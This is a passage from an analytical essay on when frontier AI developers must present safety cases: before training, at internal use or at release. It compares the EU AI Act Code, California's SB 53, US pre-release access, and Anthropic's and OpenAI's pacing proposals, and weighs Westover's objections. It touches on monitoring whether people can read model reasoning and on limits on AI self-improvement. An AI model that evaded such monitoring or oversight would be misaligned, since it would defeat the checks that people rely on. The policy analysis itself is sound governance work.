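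Korbak and colleagues want OpenAI to keep its public commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Auditors with that access could read the dissenting report and check the training team's answer against the records, as the NRC's inspectors did with engineering documents at Westinghouse, but they would still need OpenAI's permission to be there. OpenAI accepts that it can't manage these risks alone, and Lehane (2026), writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national requirements.

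In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against even a scheme in which outside auditors can halt a company's development until it answers their objections to a safety case. He compares the scheme to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He also points out that a thief could steal a company's methods even if the company never deployed a dangerous model.

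Westover is discussing safety cases for deployment, and OpenAI's guidelines address part of this objection by moving the decision earlier, to reinforcement learning. A preliminary case before pretraining would address more of it. He also worries that companies might avoid risky tests if bad results could stop their work. The July incident makes this concern realistic, since a company could prevent another such incident by testing less. The guidelines should therefore count a missing test as a gap in the safety case.

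His other main objection, which applies at any stage, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. So he thinks reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to continue, and the company would probably go ahead with a stamp of approval. OpenAI's pauses don't show whether he is right, because both followed incidents and the company had not yet published its guidelines. A better test will come when a senior reviewer thinks a safety document is weak before anything has gone wrong.

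## Laws and proposals that say when the safety argument is due

OpenAI wrote its September guidelines for itself and can change them. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose duties that developers of frontier models can't drop on their own. Both laws require a company to state its standards early and account for each model around the time of release, but they let the company choose most of those standards.

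### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the notice can be due before training starts. A large run also passes the threshold early. For example, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations spread evenly over 100 days would reach it after two days.

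The notice contains no safety argument. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for one. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a framework, which it must finalize within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and must include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen, such as when a given amount of computing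 power has been used. It may continue only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise, it must either add safeguards and reassess the model or hold the model back.

The company gives its full argument in a Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. It must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions serve the same purpose as Buhl and colleagues' expiry condition. The company must update the report when something undermines it, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. The framework and the Model Report therefore closely resemble the preliminary and operational versions of a phased safety case.

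But the AI Office does not have to approve the Model Report before release. It can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version without delay. A model used only inside a company, such as Anthropic's Model 2, generally needs no Model Report because it never reaches the market.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a signatory that departs from the Code can still argue that it complied with the Act in another way.

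### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and protect their models' weights. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments.

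The law also covers models that only staff use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This duty therefore covers Model 2, although nobody has to see the summary before staff start using such a model.

SB 53 does not give any official the power to stop a training run or a release. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. But a company violates the law if it breaks its own published framework, so thresholds that were once voluntary commitments are now legally enforceable.

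A company can still change the threshold, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's rewording of its weapons threshold in May 2026 would satisfy that rule if the company published it on time with a justification. SB 53 therefore deters a company from ignoring its threshold, but does much less to stop it from weakening the threshold when a model gets close to it. Applying new wording only to models whose training has not yet begun would close most of this gap.

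California is still deciding how to carry out the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI governance well beyond California.

### Government access before release in the United States

The federal government has no comparable statute. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Participating companies would hand over a trained model for testing, but they would not have to give anyone an argument that the model is safe.

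The arrangement has been less voluntary in practice than it sounds. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the arrangement works like licensing. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

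A developer therefore can't tell in advance which test result would lead the government to step in, so it can't write an evidence plan to meet the government's standard. Outsiders can't tell whether officials applied the same standard to each company.

### Amodei's five principles

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first attempt at a federal bill, an October draft, would have let the government block a model's release if it found an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk. The word "imminent" made the test much harder to meet. Officials would also have had to show that the model was dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that it is safe. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous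 model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much broader proposal, setting out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and control over the pace of frontier AI development. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

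Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could then block a training run as well as a release. The investor Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls this "something close to a license to train" and notes that it would not require an imminent risk. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that they aren't arbitrary or secret.

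Under the fifth principle, a model that reached a capability threshold could not go further without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei had earlier suggested an alternative, limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. A compute limit is easier to check, but it would slow careful and careless companies equally.

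Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research to improve the next one. Anthropic has started with 14 days, during which staff can still use the model for safety and security work. If a company finished a new model every 120 days, its researchers could use the newest one for 106 of those days under Anthropic's rule, but only 30 under a 90-day rule.

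Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Under his proposal, a company that complied could still be sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but thinks the safety standard Anthropic aims for is still far too low.

### Anthropic's own delays

Amodei also announced three delays at Anthropic, each at a different stage.

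Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to secure the weights better and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. The company had already limited staff access to one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models.

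The pretraining delay is the most unusual of the three. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents, but Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks without one, even though Amodei says the competing American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This counts somewhat against Greenblatt's doubt that a company would stop without evidence of danger.

But no outsider had rejected a safety argument, and Anthropic chose the length of the delay and the test for ending it. Amodei said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". To let others hold it to this, a company would state what it must achieve by then, such as a security standard that an auditor can check. Parekh says Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

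### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and, at each one, show that adequate safeguards are in place before going further. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI would use perplexity and other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold.

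The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the proposal does not specify the first cutoff or the evidence needed to pass the check. According to Parekh, the proposal also does not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

A perplexity limit could apply before pretraining, but the monitoring check is harder to schedule. Staff can test how well they monitor the current model, but the next model's reasoning may be harder to read. A developer could pass the check and then train a model that would fail it, so the agreement would need a second check soon after pretraining, before the new model gets tools.

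The table shows when each of these rules and proposals would take effect.

| | Before training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Notice to the Commission; framework with risk tiers soon afterwards | Lighter tests at trigger points the company chose | Model Report to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Published framework | Regular summaries to the state | Published transparency report |
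| US voluntary arrangement | – | – | Government access for up to 30 days beforehand |
| Amodei's principles | Risk assessment; government may block the run | Risk assessment; 60 to 90 days' wait before use in AI research | Mandatory testing; government may block the release |
| OpenAI's proposal | Evidence of safeguards before passing an agreed limit | – | – |

Current rules require developers to describe their standards early, but not to convince anyone that a model is safe before training it. Both companies' proposals would change that, though only Amodei's would give someone outside the industry the power to say no.

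### Westover's case against pacing by safety cases

On the day the two proposals came out, Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, published his objections to using safety cases for deployment to pace AI.

He argues that it would be a mistake to slow AI only by blocking dangerous deployments, even if a magic box could show whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. Blocking them would still slow AI too late and do nothing about theft.

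A late check also makes it harder for companies and countries to agree to slow down. Others have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous. The halt would have no set date, and there may be too little time left to negotiate when it comes. A company that stops now is more believable because it gives something up by stopping.

His second main objection is that nobody can yet make a compelling case that a dangerous model is safe. He therefore expects auditors to give in to pressure and approve models anyway. Without clear standards, they could also favour one company over another.

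He would rather have rules that don't require judging a particular model. One would ban using models less than six months old for AI research. If companies finished a new model every four months, researchers could never use the newest one to help build the next. Another rule would cut the computing power used for AI research, perhaps to zero. He still wants risk assessment to inform such decisions, but doesn't think the method is mature enough to be the deciding factor.

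### Replies to Westover

The best defence of pausing late comes from Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, written a month earlier about pauses in general. He argues that if a worldwide pause is impossible and the careful companies have a joint lead of six months, they should use that lead to pause at the last moment, when they could use very advanced AI to work on alignment. A month of research with a much better AI assistant may achieve as much as several months of research now. Westover accepts a version of this argument for security, since it may make sense to continue until AI can help secure a company's systems and then pause.

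The plan depends on recognising the last moment, and developers have often underestimated their models. Alexander himself calls the plan dangerous. It makes sense as a fallback if no agreement is possible, but it is a poor reason to put a legal check at the end of development.

Irving (2026) adds in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. He is discussing promises to pause if rivals do the same, but companies could explain away an auditor's complaint about a disputed safety argument just as easily.

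Westover concedes, as a minor problem, that pacing by safety cases "might pause for too long", which could delay the benefits of powerful AI and let an adversary build it first. Defenders can use this concession in reply. If nobody can make a compelling case, strict auditors will block dangerous models and stop progress, while lenient ones will let dangerous models through. Auditors can't both block and approve the same model, so his prediction that the system will approve dangerous models depends on them giving in to pressure. That is plausible, but a legislature could make it less likely by choosing who pays the auditors and who can overrule them.

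People also disagree about how bad a long halt would be. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to wait an extremely long time before restarting something so useful. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that progress depends on a rush of investment that would be hard to restart. That argument is about stopping the whole industry, whereas a rejected safety case would stop one company, and investors could move their money to a competitor. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its delays, but one morning's price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a halt of a year or more.

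### What moving the case before training would solve

The objection about theft is the easiest to partly answer. A developer can show before a run that few people can copy the weights, and an auditor can try to break in. If the auditor succeeds, the developer delays training, which is roughly what Anthropic has chosen to do until January. But a thief can also steal ideas and small-scale results, which staff produce between large runs. A check before each run would not cover that period, so the law would also need a security standard that applies all the time.

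An earlier check could also halt development sooner. If pretraining took three months, reinforcement learning two and testing one, a check before pretraining would come six months ahead of one at release. Rivals would know roughly when the check was due, which partly addresses Westover's worry about a halt that nobody can plan for. But before pretraining, the developer would have only forecasts for estimating how close it was to danger. A rule could avoid relying on those forecasts by assuming that the model will cross the next capability threshold.

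The older cfg.eu essay *Why we should regulate AI before development* proposes that governments require safety guarantees before development, especially about dangerous abilities. But there is still no method for proving that a dangerous model is safe, and moving the check earlier doesn't supply one. A developer could honestly guarantee isolation and security before development, but hardly the model's abilities, so it would still need a second approval before using the model.

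The stamp of approval could become a worse problem, since a company could cite its permission to train as evidence that the trained model is safe. Amodei would not let compliance protect companies from lawsuits, which would make the stamp less valuable. Embedded evaluators would help if they could publish what they found. Committing to criteria early, before anyone knows which company will fail them, would also make favouritism harder, even if the final decision comes late.

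Westover's concern that companies will avoid risky tests doesn't depend on when the safety case is due. Mandatory testing by outsiders would address much of it, because the company would no longer decide whether to test.

A fixed waiting period can supplement a safety case. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The period would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90, and the developer could keep training during it. An auditor can enforce the wait without judging any argument, and the hash proves which version the testers examined. If the developer also had to file its evidence plan with the hash, the plan would be dated before most of the results came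 in.

The wait would still allow training, which Westover most wants to slow, to continue at full speed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, his colleague Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. He thinks this is far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, a safety case before each training run would help companies avoid particular mistakes, but governments would have to set the overall pace by other means.
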